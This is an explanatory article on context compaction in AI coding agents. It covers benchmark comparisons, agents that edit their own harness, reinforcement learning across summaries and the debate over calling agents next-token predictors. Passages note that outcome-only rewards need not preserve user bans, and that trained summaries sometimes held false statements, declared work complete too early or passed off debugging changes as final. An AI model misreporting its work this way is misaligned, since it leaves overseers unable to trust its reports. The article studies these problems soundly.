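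A user who adds instructions during the task might prefer the summary, because the published pseudocode always keeps the first user message but has no rule for keeping later ones once they are no longer recent. The paper, however, says the method preserves users' directives for two compaction windows. The benchmarks don't test whether later instructions are kept, since the user gives the whole task at the start.

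#### What deletion saves

Much of the cost of a long session comes from reprocessing the same context on every call. If each of 200 calls adds 1,000 tokens, the model processes about 20 million input tokens. If the harness cuts the context back to 5,000 tokens whenever it reaches 16,000, the total is about 2 million. The bill falls by a smaller proportion, because the provider's discount for recently processed text doesn't cover most of a newly compacted context.

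On Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks, Nguyen and colleagues compared deletion with the harness's own summaries, using the open-weight model Kimi K2.6.

| Context limit | Method | Tasks solved | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's full window | No compaction | 59.2% | \$0.40 |
| 32,000 tokens | Summaries | 58.4% | \$0.24 |
| 32,000 tokens | CliffCompaction | 61.4% | \$0.24 |
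| 16,000 tokens | Summaries | 55.5% | \$0.26 |
| 16,000 tokens | CliffCompaction | 61.4% | \$0.19 |
| 8,000 tokens | Summaries | 43.0% | \$0.60 |
| 8,000 tokens | CliffCompaction | 50.0% | \$0.25 |

The gain of about two points over the full context is smaller than the variation between repeated runs, so it could be chance. The halved cost and the six-point lead over summaries, both at a limit of 16,000 tokens, are much clearer results. SWE-bench Verified consists of shorter software repairs, so the same limit saved less there. It reduced the cost from 19 to 17 cents per task and the success rate from 73.9 to 71.9 percent.

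#### Working past the end of the window

Compaction made the largest difference on KernelBench Level 3, where the agent has to speed up 50 GPU programs, called kernels. Without compaction, Kimi K2.7 filled its 256,000-token window after a median of 99 steps, and 98 percent of its runs ended before the 200-step limit. The average speedup was 1.30 times. With CliffCompaction and a 128,000-token limit, the speedup rose to 2.23 times after 200 steps and 3.58 times after 400.

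Part of the improvement comes from fewer failures, because the benchmark counts a problem without a correct kernel as a tenfold slowdown. The agent failed on 14 percent of problems without compaction, 6 percent after 200 steps with it and 4 percent after 400. The gain is still large when failures are excluded. Calculated from these figures, the average speedup on solved problems was about 2.0 times without compaction, 2.7 times after 200 steps with it and 4.2 times after 400.

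The harness's method of making room in the context mattered much less. Ordinary summaries led to a 3.47× speedup after 400 steps and cost \$8.10 per problem, while CliffCompaction led to a 3.58× speedup and cost \$8.32. A sliding window that dropped the oldest turns reached only 2.86×. It cost \$21.52 because the context kept changing near the beginning and so seldom qualified for the discount.

#### Other comparisons of deletion and summaries

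Observation masking clears only tool output, after a fixed number of turns. *The Complexity Trap* (Lindenbauer et al., 2025) found that agents solved as many SWE-bench Verified tasks with masking as with summaries, and at lower cost, according to *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*. The runs were much shorter than those on KernelBench, and both methods kept the original task description in the context.

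Satish and colleagues compared 65 compaction policies in nearly 35,000 runs with three open-weight models. When their Qwen agent worked on 100 issues from SWE-bench Verified, clearing old tool results at a threshold used 57 percent as many tokens as the full context and cost 71 percent as much, with about the same success rate. Summarizing the whole history used almost the same number of tokens, but the success rate fell by 11 percentage points. Clearing old results after every step reduced the cost by only 5 percent, probably because such frequent changes also lose the discount.

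Satish and colleagues' Terminal-Bench results conflict with those of Nguyen and colleagues. In the main comparison by Satish and colleagues, eleven of the twelve policies lowered Qwen's success rate by 5 to 13 points. Every policy made the agent slower, although most used only a quarter to two fifths as many tokens. Several differences could explain the conflict. The two groups used different versions of the benchmark, and Kimi K2.6 is much larger than the Qwen model. Satish and colleagues also set the compaction threshold low enough that about 85 percent of the uncompacted runs would have reached it. Their results also varied between models, so a policy that works well for one model may not suit another.

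### Agents that change their own harness

In the methods above, people wrote the rules for compaction. An agent can also write such rules for itself, along with notes, instructions and tools for later sessions. Let $u$ be a user's request, $M_j$ the stored files at the start of session $j$ and $H_j$ the harness code that builds the context from them. The model's first output is then

$$y \sim p_\theta\big(\,\cdot \mid H_j(M_j, u)\big).$$

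The parameters $\theta$ have no index because they stay the same from session to session. $M_j$ might gain a record of the user's preferences or a written procedure for publishing a new version of a program. $H_j$ might gain a tool, a different summary prompt or a new compaction threshold. By session 50, the same request can lead to quite different work, although the model still gives the same probabilities for a given context.

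Some researchers see this as a form of recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system uses its abilities to improve the machinery that produces them. In *Harness Engineering for Self-Improvement*, Weng (2026) notes that the term can mean a model that rewrites its own weights or, more broadly, one that improves the training process and the software around it.

Wang and Akella (2026), in *Agent Harnesses Need Their eBPF*, present ext, a harness for which agents write their own policies, for example on when to compact. eBPF is a Linux feature that lets users load small programs into the core of the operating system after an automatic check finds them safe. Similarly, ext loads a policy only after a verifier proves that the policy satisfies certain rules.

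In Wang and Akella's demonstration, Claude Opus 5.5, limited to 100,000 tokens of context, built a social-media server similar to Mastodon using either standard Claude Code or ext's compaction. Wang and Akella conclude that the timing of compaction decides whether the build finishes. Bad timing can end a run, because Claude Code closes a session if the context refills right after compaction three times in a row. But they ran each setup only once, so the difference between the two could be luck.

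#### One model rewriting another's harness

In *SIA* (Hebbar, Manawat and colleagues, 2026), one model improves an agent built on another. Claude Sonnet 4.6 receives the full log of an agent that runs on gpt-oss-120b, then either rewrites the agent's harness (its code and prompts) or starts further training of gpt-oss-120b. On all three tasks in the paper, Claude began with the harness and switched to training when progress stalled.

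| Task | First version | Best with harness changes only | Best with training as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naming the charge in Chinese criminal cases (accuracy) | 13.5% | 50.0% | 70.1% |
| Speeding up a GPU kernel (running time in microseconds) | about 14,300 | 12,483 | 1,017 |
| Removing noise from gene-activity data (score out of 1) | 0.048 | 0.241 | 0.289 |

On the legal task, the new harness included a separate text classifier based on how often short sequences of characters occur. Such a classifier has to learn from labeled examples, and the benchmark supplies 5,332. The weights of gpt-oss-120b stayed fixed during this phase, but the agent now included a second trained model, which probably accounts for much of the 36.5-point gain.

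Hebbar and colleagues argue that training adds knowledge that no change to the harness can supply. The kernel task supports them best, because the harness changes cut the running time by only 13 percent and training then made the kernel twelve times faster. Their example from the gene task is less convincing. After training, the agent's code rounded its results to non-negative whole numbers, but a programmer or a different model could have added the two lines of code for this to the harness. The 70.1 percent on the legal task may also be too high, since the paper describes scoring the training attempts on the test cases.

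The term "self-improving" only partly fits this system, because some of the final agent's expertise came from Claude Sonnet 4.6, which wrote the harness changes but did not do the task.

#### Cheaper agents and worse ones

A search for better harnesses can also save money without improving results. In *SoL-Pi*, Han (2026) used automated research loops to look for improvements to a coding harness and kept four, one of which concerned compaction. With both GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, the resulting agent did about as well as Pi on 51 tasks, while using 45 to 49 percent fewer tokens and costing about a third less.

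Adding to a harness can make an agent worse. Salesforce Research's *EvoHarnessBench* adds tools, written skills and specialist agents in stages and checks whether an agent can still do the tasks it could do before. Agents built on frontier models sometimes failed at tasks they had previously solved, although the models' weights hadn't changed. In the worst case, after specialist agents were added, the benchmark's measure of change on earlier tasks was −34.7 percent. Perhaps the extra options made it harder for the model to choose the right one.

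### New abilities or longer use of old ones

The kernel results seem to come mostly from the model using existing abilities for longer. Kimi K2.7 could already propose changes to a kernel, test them and respond to the measurements. Compaction let it keep doing this for 400 steps, when most runs would otherwise have stopped near step 100.

Repeated attempts can have a similar effect. Nguyen and colleagues ran Kimi K2.6 three times on each Terminal-Bench task with a 16,000-token limit. At least one attempt succeeded on 74.2 percent of the tasks, compared with 59.2 percent for a single run with the full context. A small classifier that chose among the attempts reached 69.7 percent, about the same as one run of Claude Opus 4.7. The model could evidently solve many of the additional tasks some of the time, and compaction made repeated attempts practical.

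Longer use explains the results on OOLONG-Pairs less well. GPT-5 scored 0.1 when it answered directly and 58.0 when its code could call another model. Each call still involved something that language models could already do, such as writing a short program or labeling one entry. *Language Model Harnesses can be Compositional Generalizers* (Zhang, Chakraborty and Khattab, 2026) uses the term "locally in-distribution" for tasks where the input to each call is familiar, even if the task as a whole is unlike anything in the model's training. On OOLONG, the paper reports that accuracy on individual labels was about as high in long, unfamiliar tasks as in the short ones used for training. Combining calls can therefore accomplish something that the model can't do in a single response, even though the model's own abilities are unchanged.

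Whether this works depends on how the harness and the model divide the task. On LongCoT-Mini, a set of long reasoning problems, GPT-5.2 solved 38.7 percent on its own and 50.6 percent as a recursive language model. Its score on chess problems rose from 36.6 to 93.0 percent, but its mathematics score fell from 26.0 to 5.6 percent. When Zhang and colleagues added hints about how to break the problems down, the mathematics score rose to 32.0 percent and the overall score to 65.6 percent, though some of that improvement is due to the people who wrote the hints.

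By August 2026, such combinations had achieved very high scores on difficult benchmarks. In *Prime Agent*, Karten, Zhang and Thomas describe a coding harness that uses the recursive method and is designed to improve itself as it runs. With Claude Opus 5, it scored 95.5 percent on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar interactive games, above the reported score for human experts. This single score doesn't show how much the model, the recursion and the changes the agent made as it ran each contributed.

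An agent's files can also contain information that the model never had. Suppose an agent finds that a kernel takes 1.2 milliseconds on a particular GPU and writes this in its notes. A later session can start from that figure and try to improve on it. The model alone could at best have guessed the figure, because the running time depends on hardware that it cannot measure.

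## Training a model with compaction in the loop

A better harness or a new file gives the same model different text to work from. Developers can also change the model itself by having it compact its context during training, as it will in use. Training then adjusts the parameters based on how well the model does its task after each summary.

### Three objectives

Pretraining maximizes the log-probability $\sum_t \log p_\theta(w_t \mid w_{<t})$ of an existing text with tokens $w_1, w_2, \dots$. Reinforcement learning within one context instead maximizes the expected score $\mathbb{E}[R(x, y)]$ of the model's own attempts $y$ at a task $x$.

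An agent's attempt can include many tool calls, but it has to end when the window is full. To train on longer attempts, developers put the compactions inside the attempt. Let $y_k$ be the work between two compactions and $s_k$ the summary that follows it, with $s_0$ empty. Leaving tool results and the instruction to summarize out of the notation, the aim is

$$\text{reward across compactions: maximize } \mathbb{E}\big[R(x,\; y_1 s_1\, y_2 s_2 \cdots s_K\, y_{K+1})\big],$$

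$$y_k \sim p_\theta(\,\cdot \mid x\,s_{k-1}), \qquad s_k \sim p_\theta(\,\cdot \mid x\,s_{k-1}\,y_k).$$

The score usually depends only on how the attempt ends, for example on whether the repaired program passes its tests. Nobody supplies a correct summary or grades the ones the model writes. This objective favors summaries that make success more likely once the text they replaced is gone, whereas the text objective favors summaries that resemble those in the training data.

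### How a reward at the end reaches an earlier summary

The score may arrive hundreds of tool calls after the first summary. Lu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling LLM Multi-turn RL with End-to-end Summarization-based Context Management*, worked out how to train on it anyway. Their algorithm, SUPO, does the following:

1. The model attempts the same task eight times, compacting whenever its context reaches a set length.
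2. A program scores each attempt 1 for success and 0 for failure.
3. The training code subtracts the group's average from each score and divides by the group's standard deviation. If two of the eight attempts succeed, each success gets +1.73 and each failure gets −0.58.
4. The code cuts each attempt at its compactions. Every piece begins with the task and the previous summary, and ends with the next summary or the final answer.
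5. The update makes every token that the model generated in a successful attempt more likely in its context, and every token from a failed attempt less likely. Summary tokens get the same number as all the others.

The cutting in step 4 is legitimate because the probability of a whole attempt is a product of the probabilities of its pieces, and the logarithm turns the product into a sum. The gradient, which gives the direction in which to change the parameters, is therefore

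$$\nabla J = \mathbb{E}\left[R\left(\sum_{k=1}^{K+1} \nabla \log p_\theta(y_k \mid x\,s_{k-1}) + \sum_{k=1}^{K} \nabla \log p_\theta(s_k \mid x\,s_{k-1}\,y_k)\right)\right].$$

Each term involves only one context, which fits in the window, so existing training software can calculate it.

A successful attempt may contain a poor summary, which then gets credit it doesn't deserve. Over many attempts these errors average out. Suppose the model includes a certain file path in its summary with probability $p$, and the agent succeeds 60 percent of the time with the path and 20 percent without it. The expected score is

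$$J(p) = 0.6\,p + 0.2\,(1-p), \qquad \frac{dJ}{dp} = 0.4,$$

so training pushes the model to include the path, and the push is as strong as the difference the path makes.

If a detail makes no difference to the score, the slope is zero. This probably applies to many of the rules that summaries tend to lose. For example, a ban on using the internet affects the score only if the grader checks for violations, so a reward based only on passing tests doesn't train the model to keep the ban in its summary.

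### A hidden state made of text

The formula for $s_k$ resembles a recurrent network, an older design for processing text. A recurrent network takes in one token at a time and carries a list of numbers, its hidden state, from each step to the next:

$$h_k = f_\theta(h_{k-1}, w_k).$$

In a recurrent network, earlier tokens can influence later output only through the hidden state $h$, and training adjusts the update function $f_\theta$ so that $h$ contains information useful for later steps. The summary has the same role in a compacting agent. The same parameters produce each summary from the previous summary and the new text, and training favors summaries that help with later steps.

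The parallel is closest in MemAgent, a system for answering questions about long documents. According to Lu and colleagues, the model reads a document in chunks and replaces its old memory with a new one after each chunk. They treat MemAgent as a special case of their own method in which the agent's only action is to read the next chunk.

A recurrent network is easier to train in one respect, because its state consists of numbers. The training software can calculate how a slight change in any of them would have altered the final error, and trace this back through every step. A summary consists of sampled words, and "passed" can't be changed slightly into "failed", so the software can't trace the error back through it in the same way. SUPO instead uses one number for the whole attempt, which is a much noisier signal. The agent's files also persist, so the summary is only part of its state.

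### Commercial models trained with compaction

OpenAI released GPT-5.1-Codex-Max on 19 November 2025. *Building more with GPT‑5.1‑Codex‑Max* (OpenAI, 2025) calls it the company's "first model natively trained to operate across multiple context windows". In Codex, the model compacts its session as often as a task requires, and OpenAI reports internal runs of more than 24 hours. It scored 77.9 percent on SWE-bench Verified, compared with 73.7 percent for GPT-5.1-Codex, and 58.1 percent on Terminal-Bench 2.0, compared with 52.8 percent. Compaction alone can't be credited for these gains, because the new model also had an updated foundation and ran with a higher setting for reasoning effort. The announcement doesn't describe the training objective, so it is unclear whether OpenAI rewarded the summaries the model writes when it compacts.

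Cursor, which makes a code editor, has published more about its coding model Composer. The company introduced trained self-summarization in Composer 1.5 and kept it in Composer 2, released in March 2026. Cassano and Rush's *Training Composer for longer horizons* describes a loop of ordinary self-summarization triggered at a fixed context length. The model gets some room to think before writing the summary, then resumes work from the summary and a few facts about the session, such as the plan, the remaining tasks and the number of earlier summaries. Training runs the same loop and, as in SUPO, applies the final reward to every token the model generated, including the summaries.

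Composer 2 went through all three kinds of training. According to the *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), Cursor started from Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model with about a trillion parameters, and trained it further to predict text, mostly code. Cursor then fine-tuned the model briefly before training it with reinforcement learning in the harness that customers use.

Cassano and Rush compared the trained summaries with those produced by a carefully tuned prompt. That prompt was thousands of tokens long and specified nearly a dozen sections, and the compacted contexts it produced averaged more than 5,000 tokens. Composer's own prompt contains little more than "Please summarize the conversation", and its summaries average about 1,000 tokens. On hard programming tasks, with compaction at either 40,000 or 80,000 tokens, the trained method halved the error from compaction while using a fifth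 of the tokens. They don't define this error, but it is presumably the drop in score relative to a run without compaction. If Composer also wrote the baseline's summaries, it was following a prompt it hadn't trained with, which would exaggerate the difference.

Cassano and Rush's longest example is a Terminal-Bench task in which the agent has to make the game Doom run on a simulated MIPS processor. An early version of Composer solved it in 170 turns, reducing more than 100,000 tokens of history to a summary of about 1,000. They say that several powerful models had failed the task in official results.

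A third case is GLM-5.2, an open model with 750 billion parameters. Its developers used a method that *CompactionRL* (Li, Hou and colleagues, 2026) describes in detail and tests on smaller models. *CompactionRL* and SelfCompact come from different groups.

### How much the research methods gain

Lu and colleagues compared SUPO with reinforcement learning within a single context window. They used models with 32 and 36 billion parameters on function-calling puzzles (CodeGym) and web research (BrowseComp-Plus). The 2026 conference version, *Beyond the Context Window*, added software repair. The table shows accuracy before and after training.

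| Benchmark | One context | Before | After | With summaries | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeGym | 32,000 tokens | 32.0% | 44.5% | 8 × 4,000 | 32.8% | 47.7% |
| BrowseComp-Plus | 64,000 tokens | 28.0% | 39.0% | 3 × 64,000 | 31.0% | 53.0% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 32,000 tokens | 43.6% | 48.0% | 10 × 32,000 | 46.8% | 55.0% |

Adding summaries raised the untrained models' scores by at most about three points. Training then raised scores more with summaries than without them on every benchmark. On the last two benchmarks, SUPO also had three and ten times as much total context, and its agents made nearly three times as many tool calls. On CodeGym, both methods had the same total context, but SUPO's 3.2-point lead amounts to four of 128 problems. On BrowseComp-Plus, allowing more summaries in testing than in training raised accuracy further, to 60 percent.

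An attempt that reaches its limit on steps or summaries before it produces an answer counts as a failure, even if its summaries were good. SUPO leaves such attempts out of the update. When Lu and colleagues included them, accuracy on BrowseComp-Plus was 44 percent instead of 53. Cursor tried leaving them out at small scale, saw no benefit and kept them in.

#### Less credit for earlier summaries

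SUPO gives a summary written early in an attempt as much credit as the final answer. CompactionRL instead trains a second network, called a critic, to estimate the expected reward from any context. A token gets more credit if the critic's estimates rise after it, and later changes count for less.

Since the software processes each piece of an attempt separately, the final reward would appear at the end of every piece, as though the task had ended right after each summary. CompactionRL corrects for this by multiplying the credit calculated within a piece, $A_{\text{local}}$, by a factor that depends on the number of tokens $N$ the model generated after that piece:

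$$\hat{A} = (\gamma\lambda)^{N} A_{\text{local}},$$

where $\gamma\lambda$ is slightly less than 1. If $\gamma\lambda$ is 0.9999 and 10,000 tokens follow, the summary gets 37 percent of the credit it would otherwise have had. Li and colleagues note that this only approximates the exact calculation, which would be slower because each piece would depend on the ones after it.

CompactionRL tests its method on 200 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, starting from a fine-tuned version of GLM-4.5-Air, which has 106 billion parameters. Training raised the model's score from 59.8 to 66.4 percent, or to 63.0 percent without the distance correction. The method also gives every token equal weight in the update, so that a short summary doesn't count as much as a long stretch of work. Without equal weighting, the score rose only to 60.0 percent. The paper's version of SUPO reached 61.8 percent.

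#### Other ways to divide the work

In *Scaling Long-Horizon Agent via Context Folding*, the agent can branch off to handle a subtask. When it finishes, the harness replaces the branch with a short summary of the outcome, much as PENCIL deletes finished reasoning. The training method, FoldPO, rewards the agent for dividing the task well and managing the context, as well as for the final outcome.

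*ECHO* (2026) replaces the summary with a selection of earlier turns. The agent keeps the latest three and chooses up to eight others. As *Self-Credit* (2026) explains, ECHO can credit the individual turns selected in successful attempts, whereas a summary blends its sources.

### Better summaries or better use of them

Training with compaction in the loop could improve an agent by teaching the model to write better summaries, to work better from whatever summary it has, or simply to write better code. Researchers have tried to separate these effects by changing one part at a time.

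Li and colleagues first changed only the summarizer. An agent running on the small model GLM-4.7-Flash solved 50.5 percent of the SWE-bench tasks with its own summaries, 49.0 percent with summaries from one Qwen model, and 55.5 percent with summaries from a newer Qwen model. Better summaries can therefore help an agent that hasn't changed. *ReSum* (2025) instead trains the agent to work from summaries and leaves the summarizer alone.

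They then trained models with compaction but left the summary tokens out of the update. The table compares this with their full method. All the agents compact their contexts during testing.

| Training | GLM-4.5-Air, SWE-bench | GLM-4.5-Air, Terminal-Bench | GLM-4.7-Flash, SWE-bench | GLM-4.7-Flash, Terminal-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 59.8% | 21.3% | 50.5% | 13.5% |
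| Reward in one context | 62.5% | 23.6% | 48.2% | 12.4% |
| Across compactions, summary tokens left out | 64.5% | 21.7% | 54.5% | 12.4% |
| Across compactions, summary tokens included | 66.4% | 26.2% | 56.0% | 20.2% |

More than two thirds of the improvement on SWE-bench came without any direct training of the summaries, while nearly all of the improvement on Terminal-Bench depended on training them. The effects of training the summaries and training the rest of the output aren't perfectly separated, because the same parameters produce both. A model's summaries can therefore change even when the update excludes them, and in this experiment they became shorter.

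Training can suit a model's parameters to working with or without compaction, and the gains don't always carry over to the other setup. After GLM-4.7-Flash was trained without compaction, it solved 52.5 percent of the SWE-bench tasks that way but only 48.2 percent with compaction, slightly less than before training. After GLM-4.5-Air was trained with compaction using CompactionRL, it scored 66.4 percent with compaction in an 80,000-token window and 61.8 percent without it in a 160,000-token window. Before training, it had scored about the same either way.

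In *AutoCompact*, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) trained a Qwen coding model to choose when to compact as well as what to write. A stronger model first corrected the agent's decisions as it worked, and the researchers fine-tuned the agent on 1,052 of the corrected attempts. They then used reinforcement learning, with passing the tests as the only reward. The share of SWE-bench tasks solved rose from 30.4 percent to 32.2 percent after fine-tuning and to 39.6 percent after reinforcement learning. SelfCompact, which uses written criteria and no training, reached 31.7 percent with the same model.

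With its compaction calls switched off, the trained model solved 19.9 percentage points fewer tasks on a budget of 10 cents per task, but only 1.9 points fewer on a budget of four dollars. So the compaction itself mattered a great deal on the small budget, while on the large one most of the improvement was in the parameters and remained even if the agent never compacted.

A final reward can also be too weak a signal to teach summarization. Xue and colleagues trained a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model in the simulated science laboratory, where it scored 74.9 without compaction and 75.6 with summaries from a frozen copy of the untrained model. When the model trained on its own summaries using only the final reward, it reached 81.5, but keeping only the last turn did about as well (81.2). Adding their reward for summaries that preserve the agent's next actions raised the score to 85.1. Compared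 with the final reward alone, the added reward improved scores by 1.8 points in attempts without compaction and 8.2 points in attempts with two or more compactions, as one would expect if the summaries had improved.

### The reply that it still outputs next-token probabilities

Composer, like any further-trained model, still maps tokens to next-token probabilities. Even the training update consists of next-token terms, which the score raises or lowers.

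After training across compactions, however, a model may give a token in a summary high probability because summaries containing it tended to precede success. The model need not be estimating the next token of any body of text. Some reinforcement learning methods keep an indirect link to text prediction by penalizing the model for moving away from its starting point, but SUPO, CompactionRL and AutoCompact all omit that penalty.

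Reinforcement learning within one context also rewards intermediate text for its effect on later text, so that kind of reward doesn't depend on compaction. In that setting, though, later passes still have the original problem and every earlier step as input. Compaction adds a narrower requirement, because a summary has to work for calls that no longer have the material it came from. A model can learn to write such summaries from the reward only if its training attempts continue past the compaction.

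Much of the model's ability still comes from text prediction. Cursor trained a smaller Qwen model on three amounts of text, then gave each version the same reinforcement learning. The versions that predicted code better also earned more reward. Cursor also reports that reinforcement learning raised both Composer's average score and its best score over several attempts, whereas in Verma's small models the share of problems solved at least once fell. This is some evidence that reinforcement learning gave Composer new solutions as well as greater reliability, although Cursor doesn't measure how much the summaries contributed. Whether "predictor" should refer to the function or to the purpose of the model's training is a separate dispute.

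### Whether people can read and trust the summaries

A reward for passing tests doesn't require a summary to make sense to people, or even to be true, as long as the model can work from it. The published examples are readable anyway. In the Doom summary, Composer used ordinary headings and listed the compiler settings, the errors it had fixed and the remaining fault (the program stopped before drawing a frame). It also recorded that it had rewritten parts of the user-supplied simulator and that one of these changes could hide bugs, which someone supervising the agent would want to know. One line is muddled, though, because it seems to call a compiler option required and then credits the fix to turning that option off.

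A summary can also contain a false statement that does no harm. In an example from Lu and colleagues, the agent has a list of 13 heights and must count the pairs in which the later student is taller, comparing one pair at a time. Before training, the model's summary gave the count so far, 28, but not which pairs it had compared. After training, it gave a count of 41 and the next pair to compare, (5,7). If the agent is going through the pairs in order, 41 is the correct count at that point. But the summary also contained the statement that the agent had finished all pairs up to (4,6), where the count would have been 38. An agent that continues from (5,7) still gets the right answer, but a person who resumed just after (4,6) would count three pairs twice.

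Larger samples suggest that training makes summaries somewhat more accurate. Li and colleagues had Claude Opus 5 grade summaries from 79 SWE-bench tasks on a scale from 0 to 5. Summaries from the model trained with CompactionRL averaged 3.52, compared with 3.30 for those from a model trained in one context (95 percent interval for the difference, 0.02 to 0.42). Scores of 2 or below fell from 22.2 to 11.9 percent of the total. In poor summaries, the models misdiagnosed failures, presented temporary debugging changes as the final solution, or declared the work complete too early.

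In AutoCompact, reinforcement learning reduced the share of summaries that omitted important facts about the task from 3.1 to 0.2 percent, according to a keyword search with some manual checks. But a run can fail even when its summary includes the important facts. In one summary, the version trained only by imitation recorded an unresolved syntax error and then proposed finishing without further action, and the run failed because of that error. Zhang and colleagues suggest that imitation teaches a model what summaries look like, while a reward for success also depends on whether the next action fits the facts.

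The two studies measured what the summaries contain, not how well people could follow them. It is also unclear how summaries change over longer training. With only a final reward, they shrank to about 60 tokens in Xue and colleagues' experiments but became longer and more detailed in CompactionRL. Models can also develop unwanted writing habits during training. Cursor noticed Composer leaving long chains of reasoning in code comments, and sometimes adds rewards to correct such behavior.

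People can read the summaries only because these systems carry their state as text. *Bridging the Memorization-Utilization Gap* compresses contexts sixteenfold into vectors and recovers over 98 percent of the question-answering accuracy that models get with the full context. Cassano and Rush say such methods are still much slower than text. If these methods become fast enough for agents, users checking what a compaction kept will have only lists of numbers to look at.

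## Arguments over whether the model or the whole loop is the system

Compaction, tools and files change what a model receives, and training can change the model itself. People who accept this still disagree about whether to call the resulting agent a next-token predictor, because they differ over what "predictor" means and whether the word should describe the network or the whole loop.

### The case for "still a next-token predictor"

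In a coding agent that summarizes its own context, one network with fixed parameters supplies the probabilities for every token of what makes the agent look capable: its plan, its shell commands, its patch, and the summary from which it continues. The harness copies and cuts text, runs the commands and calls the network again, but most harnesses contain no code that works out what is wrong with the user's program. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) describes the harness as a "versatile automatic prompt engineer". On the predictor view, the harness only prepares prompts and carries out the replies.

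The recent history of agents also supports this view. In 2023, projects such as AutoGPT wrapped GPT-4 in a simple loop. Beren Millidge (2023), in *Scaffolded LLMs natural language computers*, noted that such loops were not new and suggested that GPT-4 had perhaps become reliable enough to make them work. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) treats a harness as necessary but not sufficient for a competent agent, and links the rapid gains since late 2024 to the models.

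A formula makes the argument exact. Let $x_t$ be the $t$-th token that the model generates in a run, summaries included. Let $o_{<t}$ be the text that has arrived from users and tools by then, and $C$ the harness's rule for building the context. If $C$ involves no randomness of its own, the model's contribution to the probability of the whole run is

$$\prod_t p_\theta(x_t \mid c_t), \qquad c_t = C(x_{<t},\, o_{<t}).$$

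Every factor in the product is an ordinary next-token probability. Summary tokens add factors of the same form as patch tokens, and there is no extra term for planning or agency.

The claim that everything else is simple code is harder to defend. Mini-SWE-Agent is tiny, but commercial harnesses are far larger. According to *Inside Claude Code*, the code that Anthropic accidentally exposed on 30 March 2026 had more than 512,000 lines in 1,900 files. In *The biggest advance in AI since the LLM* (2026), Marcus, a longtime critic of relying on language models alone, used the leak to argue that Claude Code is "NOT a pure LLM". He pointed to a 3,167-line file with 486 branch points, nested up to 12 levels deep, and called the product neurosymbolic, meaning that it combines a neural network with explicit rules.

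Marcus credits these rules, rather than larger models, with the product's success, but he doesn't compare Claude Code with a version that lacks them. The number of lines doesn't measure how much the code contributes, since much of any large program handles displays, settings and error messages. Someone who holds the predictor view can also drop the word "simple" and keep the rest of the argument, because the formula is the same for a harness of any length.

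### The case for the loop

The formula also supports the main argument for treating the whole loop as the system. The function $p_\theta$ gives probabilities for a given context, and $C$ determines that context. The model supplies one step, and the harness determines which steps follow and what persists between them.

Suppose a model generates a command to run a project's tests. One harness runs the command and returns the failures as text. A second blocks it under a permission rule and returns an error message. A third runs it, but the output is long enough to trigger compaction before the next model call. The model generated the same command in each case, but the three agents now have different contexts and will probably act differently. Someone who knew only the model's parameters and that command couldn't predict what each agent would do next.

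Defining a next-token predictor by its inputs and outputs doesn't settle the dispute, because the whole loop also fits the definition. Define

$$q(x_t \mid x_{<t},\, o_{<t}) = p_\theta\big(x_t \mid C(x_{<t},\, o_{<t})\big).$$

This $q$ takes the entire history of a run and gives a probability for each possible next token. A compacting agent is therefore a next-token predictor in this sense, but a different one from the model inside it. Suppose a history begins with an instruction not to delete anything, and the latest summary omits it. Given the full history, the instruction can affect the predictions of $p_\theta$ but not those of $q$, because $C$ has removed it. The function $q$ also accepts histories far longer than the model's window.

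Many other things fit the same definition. A person typing, for example, produces one character after another, and some probability distribution describes each character given the ones before it. The label is accurate for the agent but gives very little information about what sort of system it is.

### Piper, Alexander and the label

Most public argument about the label "next-token predictor" concerns the network and its training. In *When "technically true" becomes "actually misleading"* (The Argument, 2026), Kelsey Piper responds to Tyler Austin Harper's claim in *The Atlantic* that language models write by guessing which word is likely to come next. Piper typed "who was the president in 1880" into the base version of GPT-2, an old and weak model, and it continued the sentence with an invented politician who had resigned under fire. Current chatbots answer such questions because of their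 further training, so Piper concludes that building a next-token predictor is only the first step in making a chatbot.

She also points out that a chatbot can write deliberately surprising text on request, which ought to be impossible if it could only produce the most likely next word. She therefore regards prediction as an ability the model can use, even in reverse, rather than as what the model is. This argument is weaker, because a request for surprising text makes unusual words likely in that context. The result can be improbable as ordinary English and still probable under $p_\theta$.

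One of Piper's readers replied that "All LLMs in all stages of production are next token predictors". The reader argued that fine-tuning and hidden instructions shift the probabilities, but that nearly all the information was already in the base model. The model does still output probabilities for the next token, as the reader says, but Piper is right that its developers no longer aim only to predict text. *Aren't AIs just predicting the next token?*, a page on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, illustrates the difference with a dirty joke. The most likely last word may be a swear word, but ChatGPT will often choose another punchline because its developers trained it not to swear.

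In Astral Codex Ten's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* (February 2026), Scott Alexander considers the reply that further training only adds layers to a machine that basically runs on prediction. He argues that this confuses the process that shaped a system with what the system does. Evolution shaped human brains for survival and reproduction, but a person working on a math problem isn't thinking about either. According to a theory called predictive coding, the brain also learns by trying to predict its next sensations, so if learning by prediction made something a mere predictor, people would be mere predictors too.

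Alexander supports this with research from Anthropic on how Claude predicts where a line of text will break. The task is next-token prediction. The researchers found that, to do it, the model represents positions in the line as points on helical shapes in a six-dimensional space and compares them by rotating those shapes. Training on prediction produced this mechanism, but "it predicts the next token" doesn't describe how the mechanism works.

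The comparison with the brain depends on a theory that may be wrong or incomplete, but the comparison with evolution is enough to support his main point, which is that a training objective doesn't tell us what mechanism the training produced. *Against LLM reductionism* makes a related objection to the word "just". Calling a model "just autocomplete" is partly accurate, but it suggests that the model only memorizes, which doesn't follow.

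None of this settles whether the harness belongs to the system. Nearly everything in the two essays would apply equally to a chatbot with no tools and no compaction. The exception is Piper's evidence that AI can work independently. Claude Code installed GPT-2 within five minutes of her request. In another window, it was modifying a video game for her, and it found a screenshot of a crash on her desktop, read the error message and fixed the bug. The model generated the commands, but other software opened the screenshot and edited the game. The reader who disagreed with her mentioned the hidden text around a user's message, which also comes from the harness. Both used evidence about the model and harness together to argue about the model.

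### Agency in the coupling

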